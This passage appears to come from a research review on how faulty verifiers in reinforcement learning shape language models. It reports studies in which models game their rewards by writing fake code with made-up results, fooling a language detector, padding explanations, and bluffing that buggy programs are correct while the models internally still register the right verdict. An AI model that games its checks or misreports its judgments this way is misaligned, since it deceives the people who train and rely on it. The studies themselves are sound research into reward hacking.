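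Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with it began writing imitation code with made-up results, and Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an exact verifier. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, but this only delayed training because one model switched to Chinese and the other fooled the language detector by filling its answers with repeated words.

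Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted wrong sums within a certain distance of the right answer. They then halved the range, so that it accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. The one-sided verifiers produced worse models, although they accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. They probably trained the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently. This bias affects the size of a number rather than favoring one label. The contrast between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones is closer to label bias.

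*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) made that contrast with a model that had to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request. One generous verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight factors when three mattered. The verifier's score ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact verifier, the true score rose to 0.87.

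For the same amount of error, generous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. Repeat runs confirmed the direction of the difference but not its size. However, Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which randomly rejecting right answers to school maths problems did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards but does not examine which errors cause which results.

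If a fact-checker supplies the reward, someone has to decide how to score "unverified". *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two existing rewards that treat it in opposite ways. One is the share of statements that the evidence supports, so an unverified statement earns no more than a false one. The other checks only whether the response contradicts the evidence, so an unverified statement does not lower the reward. If the verifier abstains too often, the first reward would discourage true statements and the second would fail to penalize false ones.

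*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows what can happen when a reward treats "not refuted" as true. Models in the study judged whether programs were correct or buggy. A test can confirm a bug but can't prove that there are none, so "correct" always earned a reward b, while "buggy" earned r only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. If a model finds such an input with probability p, calling a buggy program correct earns more on average when b is greater than p × r. One model started with p = 0.735, so if b and r were equal, it would have earned more by never reporting a bug.

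When p × r was above b, none of their runs ended with the model almost always bluffing. When it was below b, most did, unless training raised the model's success rate quickly enough. In a related logic task, a simple classifier could still recover the right verdict from a model's internal activations after the model had stopped giving it. A much larger reward for "buggy" created the opposite bias. When p × r was three times b, two models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

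Bottman and Oblomkov also rewarded abstention. Their small model was right on 70% of the school maths problems it answered, so the break-even reward for "I don't know" was 70% of the reward for a right answer. When they set the reward for "I don't know" far enough above that level, the model ended up answering no more than a fifth of the problems.
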